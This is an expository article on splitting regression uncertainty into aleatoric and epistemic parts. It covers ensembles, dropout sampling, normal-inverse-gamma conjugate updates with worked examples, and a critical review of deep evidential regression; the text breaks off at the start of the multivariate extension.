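# Separating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in single-pass regression models

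## Two kinds of uncertainty in a regression prediction

Regression is the prediction of a number from an input, such as a house price from a description of the house, or the distance to each point of a scene from a photograph. Many regression models also output an error bar, which can be wide for two different reasons. In an invented example, a neural network that estimates distances from single photographs gives the same answer for two pixels, 12 metres, give or take 2. The first pixel lies on a shop window, where reflections make distance hard to read from any one photograph. The second lies on a pedestrian in plain view, but the training photographs contained hardly any people. Kendall and Gal (2017) found this pattern in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, where they mapped both kinds of uncertainty over photographs. One was large on reflective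 surfaces and distant objects, and the other was large on things that were rare in training, such as people.

Users of the network would want to distinguish these two pixels because they call for different actions. More training photographs of people would shrink the second error bar, whereas more photographs of windows would barely change the first. The remedy for the first, if there is one, is a different instrument or a wider safety margin. Until the network is trained on more photographs of people, the second error bar is also less reliable, because few examples give few opportunities to correct the network's predictions.

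### The two terms of the variance

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true relation between input and outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about that relation. In the models discussed here, it is usually the variance of an unknown mean. Kendall and Gal, like many others, define epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more data and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that does not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this definition.

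Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the information the model has. The uncertainty about the distance to the shop window is aleatoric for a network that works from one photograph, but a second photograph from another angle might settle the distance and show that some of the apparent noise had structure. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the example of a die roll, which is random only relative to a model that does not track the die's motion. They make an exception for quantum events, where the randomness is part of the physics.

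The law of total variance puts the two kinds on one scale. Suppose that at some input the outcome y comes from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that nobody knows either exactly, so that there is a range of plausible values for each. Then

Var[y] = E[σ²] + Var[μ].

The total variance of the predicted outcome y is the sum of E[σ²] and Var[μ]. The term E[σ²] is the noise variance averaged over its plausible values, which is the aleatoric part. The term Var[μ] measures how widely the plausible means are scattered, which is the epistemic part. They add up because, if m is the average of μ, the error of the prediction m is y − m = (y − μ) + (μ − m). When this is squared and averaged, the first piece gives E[σ²] and the second gives Var[μ]. The cross term vanishes because, for any fixed μ and σ², the outcome's deviations from μ average to zero. This argument does not assume a Gaussian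 distribution.

The 2-metre error bar is a standard deviation, so the total variance is 4 square metres for both pixels. The window might split as 3.8 + 0.2 and the pedestrian as 0.6 + 3.4. The formula does not show uncertainty about the noise level σ², because the first term averages over the possible values of σ² and the second term does not include that uncertainty.

The distinction is older than deep learning. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, an early neural-network paper, divides the gap between the observed target and the network's output into the network's error in estimating the true regression and noise. In the paper, confidence intervals cover only the estimation error, while prediction intervals cover the whole gap and are therefore always wider.

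### A network that outputs a mean and a variance

An ordinary regression network has one output and learns by minimising squared error, which leaves it with at best a single error bar for all inputs. In 1994 Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added a second output unit for the variance, with an exponential function to keep it positive. Call the two outputs μ̂ and σ̂², with hats to keep them apart from the true values. The network treats each label y as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one label is

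½ log σ̂² + (y − μ̂)² / (2σ̂²) + constant.

The two terms pull against each other, as *Predicting Steel Fatigue Life from Micrographs Using Physics-Informed Deep Learning* (2026), a recent application of this loss, explains. A larger σ̂² makes any given miss cheaper but costs more through the logarithm. For a single miss of size r the minimum lies at σ̂² = r², so the network needs no labels for the variance; the squared misses take their place. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the de facto method beneath many modern approaches to uncertainty in regression. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the noise varies with the input.)

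What does σ̂² measure, then? Imagine a great many labels at one input, with μ̂ held where it is. The best σ̂² is now the average squared miss, and that works out as

σ̂² = σ² + (μ − μ̂)².

The variance output is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the fitted mean. Nix and Weigend noted this, and their two experiments each illustrate one component. The first used artificial data with known noise and 1,000 training examples. On 100,000 new points, the predicted error bars had a correlation of 0.548 with the sizes of the actual errors, close to the 0.584 for the true noise level, so the output mostly reflected noise. The second used a recording of laser intensity in which the only appreciable noise was rounding error, so any predicted variance above that level reflected error in the fitted mean. The output underestimated this error on new data, where 88.0% of the errors fell within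 two predicted standard deviations, compared with the 95.4% expected for a Gaussian.

The misfit term reflects epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that this uncertainty produces errors on the training labels, and often it does not. A network that fits its training labels too closely has small errors on them, so its variance output shrinks too. Nix and Weigend guarded against this by fitting the mean on one half of the data and making the first estimate of the variance on the other half. The loss contains no term for inputs unlike anything in the training set, so σ̂² there is whatever the trained weights happen to extrapolate to.

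A better scoring rule does not solve this problem either. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that rules of this type guarantee recovery of the true distribution only in expectation, in effect with infinitely many labels for the given input, and that no epistemic uncertainty about that input would then remain. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained this way as "oblivious" to its epistemic uncertainty.

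Training can also make epistemic uncertainty look aleatoric. The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean is proportional to (y − μ̂)/σ̂². If the network fits a region badly early on, its predicted variance rises there, which shrinks the gradient, and the region may stay badly fitted. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) shows a network failing to fit a simple sine curve and suggests this as the likely cause. Such a network outputs a large noise variance where the outcome is in fact quite predictable. To avoid this problem, Nix and Weigend trained in three phases, fitting the mean before using the predicted variance to weight the errors.

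### Disagreement as a measure of ignorance

The usual way to estimate Var[μ] is to obtain several means and measure how much they differ. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several mean-and-variance networks (five by default) on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and data order. The average of the five variances estimates E[σ²], and the variance of the five means estimates Var[μ]. If the five means for the pedestrian's distance are 9.5, 10.5, 12, 13.5 and 14.5 metres, their average is 12 and their variance is 3.4, the epistemic part given above.

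The networks should agree where there are labels, because they are trained to fit the same values, and differ elsewhere. On a toy problem with 20 training points from a noisy cubic curve, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that the ensemble improved the predicted uncertainty most at inputs far from the data. However, disagreement among networks trained on one dataset is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) divide epistemic uncertainty into a part caused by randomness in training and a part caused by which dataset was drawn. An ensemble captures the first part, which was the larger one in their experiments. That would explain why ensembles do as well as they do.

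Dropout sampling gets several means from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on at prediction time and run the same input through the network many times. They take the sample variance of the outputs as the model's uncertainty and add a constant for the noise. They derive this method as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which averages over all the weights that the data leave plausible. The approximation is rough. According to Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, dropout sampling tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, and the size of its estimate depends on the dropout rate, which also controls how strongly training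 constrains the network.

Kendall and Gal combined dropout sampling with a learned variance output to estimate the aleatoric and epistemic terms together. They trained on all or part of Make3D, a set of laser-scanned scenes, and tested on held-out Make3D images and on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. The NYUv2 test involves distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it is used on. They averaged each variance over all the test pixels.

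| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| A quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

Quadrupling the training data cut the epistemic variance by nearly two thirds but barely changed the aleatoric variance. On the unfamiliar indoor scenes, the epistemic variance rose while the aleatoric variance fell slightly. A user who saw only the aleatoric variance would have judged the predictions for the unfamiliar rooms slightly more reliable than those for the familiar scenes.

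These figures change in the right directions, but Kendall and Gal had no true variances to compare them with, so we can't tell whether the values in either column are the right size. The separation is also less clean than it looks in the table. When they modelled each uncertainty alone, the two ranked pixels similarly, and they concluded that each tends to compensate for the other's absence. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) also argues that variance outputs may not measure aleatoric uncertainty alone, because inputs with a high predicted variance will tend to be unusual.

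These methods require repeated computation. An ensemble of five takes five times the training, memory and storage of one network, as Gillis and Trappenberg note, and every prediction needs five runs. Dropout sampling needs only one trained network but many runs. Gal and Ghahramani expected the runs to be done in parallel, adding no time. Kendall and Gal found this hard in practice because the graphics processor ran short of memory. Their network processed an image in 150 milliseconds, but taking 50 dropout samples often made it 50 times slower, or 7.5 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. They opened their paper with a fatal crash in 2016, in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and ended it by calling for a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in real time.

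A single-pass model gives its prediction and its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties from one run of one network, without sampling or an ensemble. In timings by Amini and colleagues on nine small regression datasets, a single-pass network took about 1 millisecond, while five parallel runs of dropout or of an ensemble took about 3 to 4 milliseconds. A recent example, *CUPID* (2026), attaches an estimator of both uncertainties to a single model.

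### What it means for the split to be identified

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the differences between networks that fit the labels about equally well. A single-pass model has only one set of weights, so it can't make this comparison. It has to produce both the aleatoric and epistemic terms from those weights, which raises the question of whether training can determine both.

Statisticians say that a quantity is identified if the distribution of the data, together with stated assumptions, determines it. If different values fit equally well, the quantity is not identified. The smallest example takes two lines:

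If we observe only the sum a + b, and it equals 4, then a could be 3.8 and b 0.2, or a could be 0.6 and b 3.4.

Here the data identify the sum but not a. A million more measurements of the sum would all be 4 and would not narrow down the value of a. If we have reason to assume that b = 0.2, then a must be 3.8 and is identified, but that answer is only as reliable as the assumption. The two solutions are the splits for the window and the pedestrian, two pixels with the same prediction and the same error bar.

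## The normal-inverse-gamma model when observations are counted

Repeated measurements of one quantity can separate noise from ignorance. The scatter of the readings around their average shows how noisy the measurement is, and the number of readings shows how precisely the average estimates the true value. Bayesian statistics has an exact calculation for this case, and the best-known single-pass regression models use its formulas.

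### Conjugate priors

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution over the plausible values of an unknown before any data arrive. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood (the probability of the data under each value) and rescaled to total one. For many priors the posterior has no simple formula. A prior is conjugate to a likelihood if the posterior always belongs to the same family as the prior, so that new data change only the family's parameters. Murphy (2007), in *Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution*, builds such priors by giving them the same algebraic form as the likelihood.

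Suppose we know the noise variance σ² and want to learn only the mean μ. Murphy shows that n readings with average ȳ are then equivalent to a single reading of ȳ with variance σ²/n. A Gaussian prior with centre γ and variance σ²/ν therefore acts like ν earlier readings that averaged γ. The virtual count ν stands for a number of observations, whether or not anyone made them, and need not be a whole number. After n real readings, the variance of μ is σ²/(ν + n). The variance of the next reading is σ² + σ²/(ν + n), which is the noise plus the remaining uncertainty about the mean.

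### The distribution and its four parameters

Usually we do not know σ² either. The conjugate prior for both unknowns is the normal-inverse-gamma (NIG) distribution. Drawing a pair (μ, σ²) from it takes two steps:

σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α, β)

μ given σ² ~ Gaussian(γ, σ²/ν)

The inverse-gamma is a distribution over positive numbers, with shape α and scale β. Each pair describes a complete Gaussian for the outcome, so the NIG is a second-order distribution, a distribution over possible outcome distributions. Its density is

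p(μ, σ²) = [β^α √ν / (Γ(α) √(2πσ²))] · (1/σ²)^(α+1) · exp(−[2β + ν(μ − γ)²] / (2σ²)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

The variance of μ contains σ² because, as Murphy points out, σ² sets the scale of measurement, so a prior equivalent to ν readings has to be vaguer when the readings are noisier. Including σ² in the variance also makes μ and σ² dependent. Amini and colleagues introduce the NIG as an approximation that factorises into separate distributions for μ and σ², but the density they write down is the standard one, which keeps the dependence.

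The centre γ is based on ν observations, and the variance on 2α observations whose squared deviations add up to 2β. The two counts can differ because we may know more about an instrument's noise than about what it measures. A forensic application, *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), sets ν = 0 and α = 2, so its prior has no information about the mean and four observations' worth about the variance. It sets β so that the variance's prior mean is three times the variance of the data and its prior mode equals the variance of the data, a choice that errs towards overestimating the noise.

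Notation differs between sources. *Multivariate Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert and Lavin, 2021) uses κ instead of ν for the count behind the mean, and ν for the count behind the variance. *EviDep* (2026), a model that estimates the severity of depression, uses γ for the count behind the mean.

The aleatoric and epistemic parts follow from the two steps of the draw. The average of an inverse-gamma distribution is β/(α − 1), provided that α is greater than 1, so

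aleatoric part: E[σ²] = β/(α − 1).

For any fixed σ², the mean μ has variance σ²/ν around the same centre γ. Averaging over σ² gives

epistemic part: Var[μ] = E[σ²]/ν = β/(ν(α − 1)).

The epistemic variance is therefore the aleatoric variance divided by ν, so its share of the total variance, 1/(1 + ν), depends only on ν.

### The update, with three readings

The likelihood of n readings depends on them only through their average ȳ and their sum of squared deviations S = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)². Up to a constant, it is

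(1/σ²)^(n/2) · exp(−[S + n(μ − ȳ)²] / (2σ²)).

Multiplying this by the NIG density raises the power of 1/σ² by n/2, which adds n/2 to α. The bracket in the exponent becomes

2β + S + ν(μ − γ)² + n(μ − ȳ)².

Completing the square merges the two terms that contain μ:

ν(μ − γ)² + n(μ − ȳ)² = (ν + n)(μ − γ′)² + [νn/(ν + n)](ȳ − γ)²,

where γ′ is the average of γ and ȳ with weights ν and n. The product again has the form of an NIG density, so we can read off its parameters. The right-hand column below works through an example with the prior γ = 0, ν = 1, α = 2, β = 1 and the readings 1, 2 and 3, for which n = 3, ȳ = 2 and S = 2.

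| Parameter | Value after n readings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| γ | (νγ + nȳ)/(ν + n) | (0 + 6)/4 = 1.5 |
| ν | ν + n | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| α | α + n/2 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 |
| β | β + S/2 + νn(ȳ − γ)²/(2(ν + n)) | 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 |

The aleatoric part is 3.5/2.5 = 1.4, the epistemic part is 1.4/4 = 0.35, and the total is 1.75.

Every reading adds one to ν and one to 2α. Meinert and Lavin use this to correct Amini and colleagues' formula for the total evidence in an NIG from 2ν + α to ν + 2α. The update doesn't change the difference between the two counts, which the prior sets, here at 2α − ν = 3. If the prior makes the counts equal, the update reduces to one weighted average. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this form in *HERE*, a system that steers a camera to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. They average the current pair, γ and γ² + β/α, with the mean reading and the mean squared reading,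 weighting each pair by its count.

Taking the readings one at a time leads to the same posterior and shows how the split moves on the way.

| Readings so far | γ | ν | α | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 1.75 |

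The third reading raised the epistemic part slightly. It was 2 above the centre at that point, which increased the noise estimate by more than the extra count could offset. So even in this exact calculation, a single observation can increase epistemic uncertainty, although more data reduces it on average.

When there are few readings, the aleatoric part includes some of the error in the prior guess about the mean, as well as noise. Of the final β of 3.5, the scatter of the readings contributed only 1, while the gap between the prior centre of 0 and the readings' average of 2 contributed 1.5. If the prior centre had been 2, β would have ended at 2, with an aleatoric part of 0.8 and an epistemic part of 0.2.

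### The Student-t predictive

To predict the next outcome y, we have to average over everything we do not know about μ and σ². Averaging over μ is easy if we hold σ² fixed. The outcome is μ plus noise, so its variance is σ²/ν + σ², and

y given σ² ~ Gaussian(γ, σ²(1 + ν)/ν).

Next, multiply this Gaussian by the inverse-gamma density of σ² and integrate over σ². Leaving out constants, the integral is

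∫ (σ²)^(−α−3/2) · exp(−[β + ν(y − γ)²/(2(1 + ν))] / σ²) dσ².

An integral of this form, ∫ x^(−a−1) exp(−b/x) dx, equals Γ(a)/b^a. Here a is α + ½ and b is the square bracket, so the density of y is proportional to

[β + ν(y − γ)²/(2(1 + ν))]^(−(α+½)).

The bracket is the value that β would take after an observation of y, and α + ½ is the value that α would take. Dividing the bracket by β gives

[1 + (y − γ)²/(2α s²)]^(−(2α+1)/2), with s² = β(1 + ν)/(να).

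This is a Student-t distribution with location γ, squared scale s² and 2α degrees of freedom. A Student-t looks like a Gaussian with heavier tails, and the degrees of freedom control how heavy they are.

The squared scale is not the variance. A Student-t with d degrees of freedom has variance s²·d/(d − 2) when d is greater than 2, which for d = 2α is

s² · α/(α − 1) = β(1 + ν)/(ν(α − 1)) = β/(α − 1) + β/(ν(α − 1)).

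By the law of total variance, the right-hand side is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. In the example, s² = 3.5 × 5/(4 × 3.5) = 1.25 with 7 degrees of freedom, so the variance is 1.25 × 7/5 = 1.75, the total found above.

The Student-t has heavy tails because σ² is uncertain. The true noise variance might be well above 1.4, which makes large misses more likely than a single Gaussian allows. In the example, this makes little difference at the 95% level, where the interval is 1.5 ± 2.64, against ± 2.59 for a Gaussian with the same variance. At the 99.9% level, it is ± 6.05 against ± 4.35. As α grows, the Student-t approaches a Gaussian, and Meinert and Lavin found the two almost indistinguishable beyond 13 degrees of freedom.

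### What happens with more readings

If further readings also contain equal numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s, their average stays at 2 and their mean squared deviation stays at 2/3.

| n | ν | α | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Standard deviation of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1.400 | 0.3500 | 1.14 |
| 30 | 31 | 17 | 0.808 | 0.0261 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 301 | 152 | 0.682 | 0.0023 | 0.056 |
| 3,000 | 3,001 | 1,502 | 0.668 | 0.0002 | 0.017 |

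The aleatoric part approaches 2/3, while the epistemic part goes to zero. The update formulas show why this happens for any prior. In β, the sum of squares grows in proportion to n, but the term for the bad prior guess never exceeds ν(ȳ − γ)²/2, where ν is the prior value. Since α − 1 grows as n/2, dividing β by it gives roughly the mean squared deviation of the readings, which approaches the true noise variance with enough independent readings. The epistemic part is the same quantity divided by ν + n, so it falls as 1/n. In the forensic application, which updates on 351 data points from ν = 0, uncertainty about the mean would make up only 1/352 of the total variance.

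This convergence requires a correctly specified model. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) states that a second-order distribution tends to concentrate around the true parameter values as data accumulate, but that a misspecified model causes problems for any measure of uncertainty.

### Uncertainty about the noise level

The parameter α carries the uncertainty about σ² itself, which neither part of the variance includes. When α is greater than 2, the standard deviation of σ² is

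E[σ²]/√(α − 2).

After three readings, the estimate of the noise variance is 1.4, with a standard deviation of 1.4/√1.5, or about 1.14. A second NIG with the same γ and ν but with α = 101 and β = 140 has the same aleatoric part, 1.4, and the same epistemic part, 0.35, but its standard deviation for the noise variance is only 0.14. Someone who sees only the two parts can't tell that the first estimate of the noise variance rests on 7 observations of the variance and the second on 202.

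Uncertainty about σ² is still uncertainty about the relation between input and outcome, so arguably it is epistemic too. Lee and colleagues include it by using the entropy of the whole NIG, which measures how spread out the distribution is over μ and σ² together. In the example, the readings reduce this entropy only from 1.94 to 1.79, while Var[μ] falls from 1 to 0.35. The entropy falls less because the readings also make larger values of σ² plausible.

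Entropy also has drawbacks. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) notes that the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative without limit and changes when the variables are rescaled. Switching the readings from metres to centimetres would add 13.8 to the entropy of any NIG. Rescaling multiplies both parts of the variance split by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, propose formal criteria for judging both kinds of measure. Var[μ] is the natural choice for dividing the predicted variance, as long as we remember what it leaves out.

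### Why the split means something here

The readings can separate the two parts because they share one mean, so their scatter around a common average can only be noise. Suppose instead that half of the readings came from an object of length 1 and half from an object of length 3, and that the instrument made no errors. If we pooled them, the aleatoric part would settle at 1 and the epistemic part would vanish. That is a fair description for someone who doesn't know which object comes next, but it is wrong for a model that receives the object as its input, because the noise variance is zero for both objects.

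The epistemic part also comes out too small if we count the same information more than once. In the example, ν = 4 represents three readings plus a prior that we chose to weight as one more. If we entered each reading ten times, for a total of thirty, the formulas would give the second row of the last table, and the epistemic part would drop from 0.35 to 0.026 without any new information. Nearly identical readings, such as successive frames of a video, cause a milder version of this error.

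Most inputs in an ordinary regression dataset occur once, with one label, so there are few repeated readings to count. Bayesian regression on a network's last layer keeps the conjugate calculation by having all inputs share one set of unknown weights. The network of Amini and colleagues instead outputs ν without counting observations. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing CT scans, cautions that NIG parameters predicted this way need not describe the posterior of any conjugate update.

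## Deep evidential regression, a network that outputs the four parameters

Deep evidential regression trains an ordinary neural network to output γ, ν, α and β for each input. The formulas for counted observations then convert these four numbers into a prediction, its aleatoric uncertainty and its epistemic uncertainty. Amini and colleagues adapted the method from classification, where earlier evidential networks output a distribution over class probabilities. Some of those classifiers needed examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Amini's group wanted a regression method that needed neither such examples nor repeated runs.

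### From the input to four numbers

The network has the same layers as an ordinary regression network except for the last, which has four output units instead of one. For an image, it produces four maps, one for each parameter, with a value at every pixel. The centre γ can be any number, so its output is unconstrained. The other three outputs pass through the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), which makes any number z positive and barely changes large positive ones. The network then adds 1 to the output for α, because the average noise variance β/(α − 1) exists only when α is above 1.

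Suppose the last layer produces 1.5, 3.98, 2.41 and 3.47 for some input. After rounding, the constraints give γ = 1.5, ν = 4, α = 3.5 and β = 3.5. The readings 1, 2 and 3 led to the same values in the conjugate calculation, so the uncertainties are also the same, 1.4 for the aleatoric part and 0.35 for the epistemic part. But ν = 4 is now the softplus of 3.98, not a count of three readings plus a prior equivalent to one more.

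Both parts of the variance grow without bound as α approaches its limit of 1, and this matters in practice. In *EPIC*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) used the method to predict the energies of 79,020 crystal structures. α came within 0.00001 of 1 for 525 of the structures, which they ranked as the most uncertain.

### The likelihood term

The main part of the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the label y under the Student-t predictive:

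For a target y and network outputs γ, ν, α and β, the negative log-likelihood is ½ log(π/ν) − α log Ω + (α + ½) log(ν(y − γ)² + Ω) + log(Γ(α)/Γ(α + ½)), with Ω = 2β(1 + ν).

For the output above, a label of 1.5 lies at the centre and gives a loss of 1.07, while a label of 4 gives a loss of 3.22. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. As with the mean-and-variance loss, there are no labels for the uncertainties, so the network has to learn ν, α and β from the sizes of its errors.

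### The evidence regulariser

To this term Amini and colleagues add an evidence regulariser, a training penalty that lowers the virtual counts where the prediction misses:

λ · |y − γ| · (2ν + α).

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the prediction misses a label of 4 by 2.5 and 2ν + α is 11.5, so the penalty is 28.75λ. With λ = 0.01, it adds 0.29 to the likelihood term of 3.22. With λ = 0.1, it adds 2.88 and nearly doubles the loss.

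Deep Evidential Regression adds a penalty, weighted by λ, because the likelihood term alone gave overconfident estimates. On the paper's toy problem, the epistemic uncertainty away from the training data decayed to zero as λ decreased and became inflated when λ was too large.

Earlier evidential classifiers used a different penalty. It measured how far the predicted distribution was from one that favours no class, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The counterpart in regression would be an NIG with no evidence, ν = 0 and α = 0, but that is not a proper probability distribution. With ν = 0, the mean is equally likely to be anywhere on an infinite line, and no such density can integrate to one. Replacing the zero with a small count ε gives a proper distribution, but the divergence then contains the term ½ log(ν/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. (The formula printed in the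 supplement to *Deep Evidential Regression* omits this term.) Amini and colleagues tried such a version and found it so sensitive to ε that no value of λ gave the effect they wanted.

"Deep Evidential Regression" also gives a principled reason for multiplying the evidence by the size of the prediction error, which is to remove evidence only where it is misleading. A classifier can exempt the evidence for the correct class, but a regression label is one point on a continuous line, so there is no finite list of wrong answers to penalise. Multiplying by the error avoids the need for such a list.

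A prediction can miss because of noise alone. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and γ is exactly right, the average miss is still about 0.8σ. The penalty therefore pushes ν down ten times as hard, on average, at an input with σ = 2 as at one with σ = 0.2, even if the mean is known perfectly at both. Lower ν means a larger epistemic share, so the network can report noise as epistemic uncertainty. A reviewer objected that the method conflates the two kinds of uncertainty. In reply, Amini and colleagues trained on artificial data whose noise was greatest in the middle of the training range, and in their plots the network appeared to keep the two apart. For this experiment, however, they measured each miss in standard deviations instead of in the units of y. This removes the dependence on σ, so the result supports the altered penalty and not the one in their other experiments.

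The units of y matter for the same reason. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the penalty by 100 but only adds a constant to the likelihood term, so λ needs retuning unless the labels are first standardized. Amini and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the toy problem and 0.1 for depth estimation, and they list tuning λ among the method's main limitations. *SURE* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a system that matches points between two photographs, uses λ = 1.

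The penalty also acts only on training examples, so for unfamiliar inputs ν is an extrapolation, like the variance output of a mean-and-variance network. Amini and colleagues conceded to the same reviewer that nothing guarantees high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on experiments to show that it usually rises there. They also agreed that the penalty detects evidence for a wrong answer, not a lack of evidence.

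### Virtual counts without observations

The loss comes from the conjugate model, but training does not perform the conjugate update. The network has no prior NIG to update, and the single label at an input does not increase ν by one. Instead, training on that label slightly changes the shared weights, which changes all four outputs at this input and at many others. Meinert and Lavin point out that each predictive distribution is technically fitted to one data point, although a well-behaved network will give similar outputs for similar inputs.

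Amini and colleagues head their derivation "Type II Maximum Likelihood Loss". Type II maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters of a prior to make the observed data as probable as possible, which describes the procedure well. Training fits the NIG itself to the data, whereas the conjugate calculation uses the data to update a fixed prior to a posterior. The value of ν is therefore whatever minimises the loss, and the likelihood term alone does not determine it.

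The parameter ν also need not grow as data accumulate. The training loss is an average over examples, so ten times as many examples from the same source would estimate that average more precisely but leave its minimum in much the same place. In the conjugate calculation, they would add ten times as much to ν. Amini and colleagues describe every training example as adding support to the evidential distribution, but no term in the loss accumulates this support across examples. Haußmann and colleagues report in their review that, depending on the loss and the regulariser, the learned epistemic uncertainty may not vanish even with unlimited data.

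*ELECTRIC*, the CT method, outlines a version closer to the conjugate model. Its network would output the size, mean and scatter of a virtual set of readings, and the exact update formulas would combine these with a fixed weak prior. Every output would then be an NIG that some update could produce, although the network would still estimate the number of readings rather than count them. The experiments use the original four outputs, and the epistemic pattern was unstable across training stages. *ELECTRIC* addresses this by averaging the estimates from eight saved versions of the network.

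The original derivation also contains two slips. One is the claim that the NIG factorises. This does not affect the method, because the loss is that of the standard NIG, but Li and colleagues repeat the independence assumption. Meinert and Lavin also write their joint prior as a product of separate distributions in one appendix.

The other slip, the total count of 2ν + α that Meinert and Lavin corrected to ν + 2α, does affect training, because the penalty uses it. The two totals can be close (11.5 and 11 in the example), but they weight the parameters differently. A unit of ν adds twice as much to the penalty as a unit of α under the original total, and half as much under the corrected one. The original penalty therefore pushes ν down four times as hard relative to α, which favours a larger epistemic share, and no choice of λ can correct the ratio.

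### The original experiments

Amini and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial curve, y = x³ with Gaussian noise. They trained a network with three hidden layers on inputs between −4 and 4 and plotted its outputs for inputs between −6 and 6. With λ = 0.01, the epistemic uncertainty was small within the training range and grew outside it. Meinert and Lavin criticised this design because a network cannot learn about a region where it has no examples. In their view, a better test would vary the density of the data.

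The second test used nine small regression datasets, each split at random into training and test sets 20 times. Amini and colleagues compared root mean squared error (RMSE) and negative log-likelihood (NLL) with published results for dropout sampling and ensembles. Lower is better for both. Five of the nine datasets are shown here.

| Dataset | RMSE: dropout | RMSE: ensemble | RMSE: evidential | NLL: dropout | NLL: ensemble | NLL: evidential |
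|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 5.23 | 6.03 | 5.85 | 3.04 | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| Energy | 1.66 | 2.09 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| Power | 4.02 | 4.11 | 4.23 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 2.81 |
| Protein | 4.36 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 2.89 | 2.83 | 2.63 |
| Yacht | 1.11 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 1.18 | 1.03 |

The evidential network had the lowest NLL on seven of the nine datasets and came within 0.02 of the best on the other two. Dropout was more accurate on six of the nine. These are good results for a single network that also ran faster than both of the other methods. But the NLL is computed from the whole Student-t predictive distribution, so it does not depend on how the variance divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

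In their largest test, depth estimation, Amini and colleagues trained networks on more than 27,000 indoor photographs with measured depths and tested them on other indoor scenes. The evidential network was about as accurate as an ensemble of five networks, with an RMSE of 0.024 against 0.023. It took 3 milliseconds per run, compared with 10 for the ensemble and 31 for five dropout samples, and had a fifth of the ensemble's parameters. Its error fell steadily as they discarded the most uncertain pixels. They also checked interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated probability. On average, this share differed from the stated probability by 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout.

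They then gave the indoor networks photographs of outdoor driving. The evidential network's uncertainty rose clearly, and it distinguished these photographs from indoor ones about as well as the other methods did. However, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction, which can rise with either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. In another test, they altered the indoor photographs slightly in the direction that most increased the error, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty grew with the size of the alteration. They compared the aleatoric estimates with those of a mean-and-variance network on only a few images, where both methods marked mirrors and dark areas as noisy.

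These experiments tested whether the uncertainty estimates fitted the labels, ranked the errors and rose on unusual inputs. None of them checked the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty against a known value. Amini and colleagues knew the true noise level for the cubic curve but reported only plots, and they had no reference value for epistemic uncertainty on any dataset.

### Several outcomes at once

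Some tasks have several outcomes per input, such as the three coordinates of a point. One could give each coordinate its own NIG, but this ignores correlations between their errors. Meinert and Lavin replace the NIG by its multivariate counterpart, the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution. The unknown noise variance σ² becomes an n × n covariance matrix Σ, and the two-step draw becomes

Σ ~ inverse-Wishart(Ψ, k)

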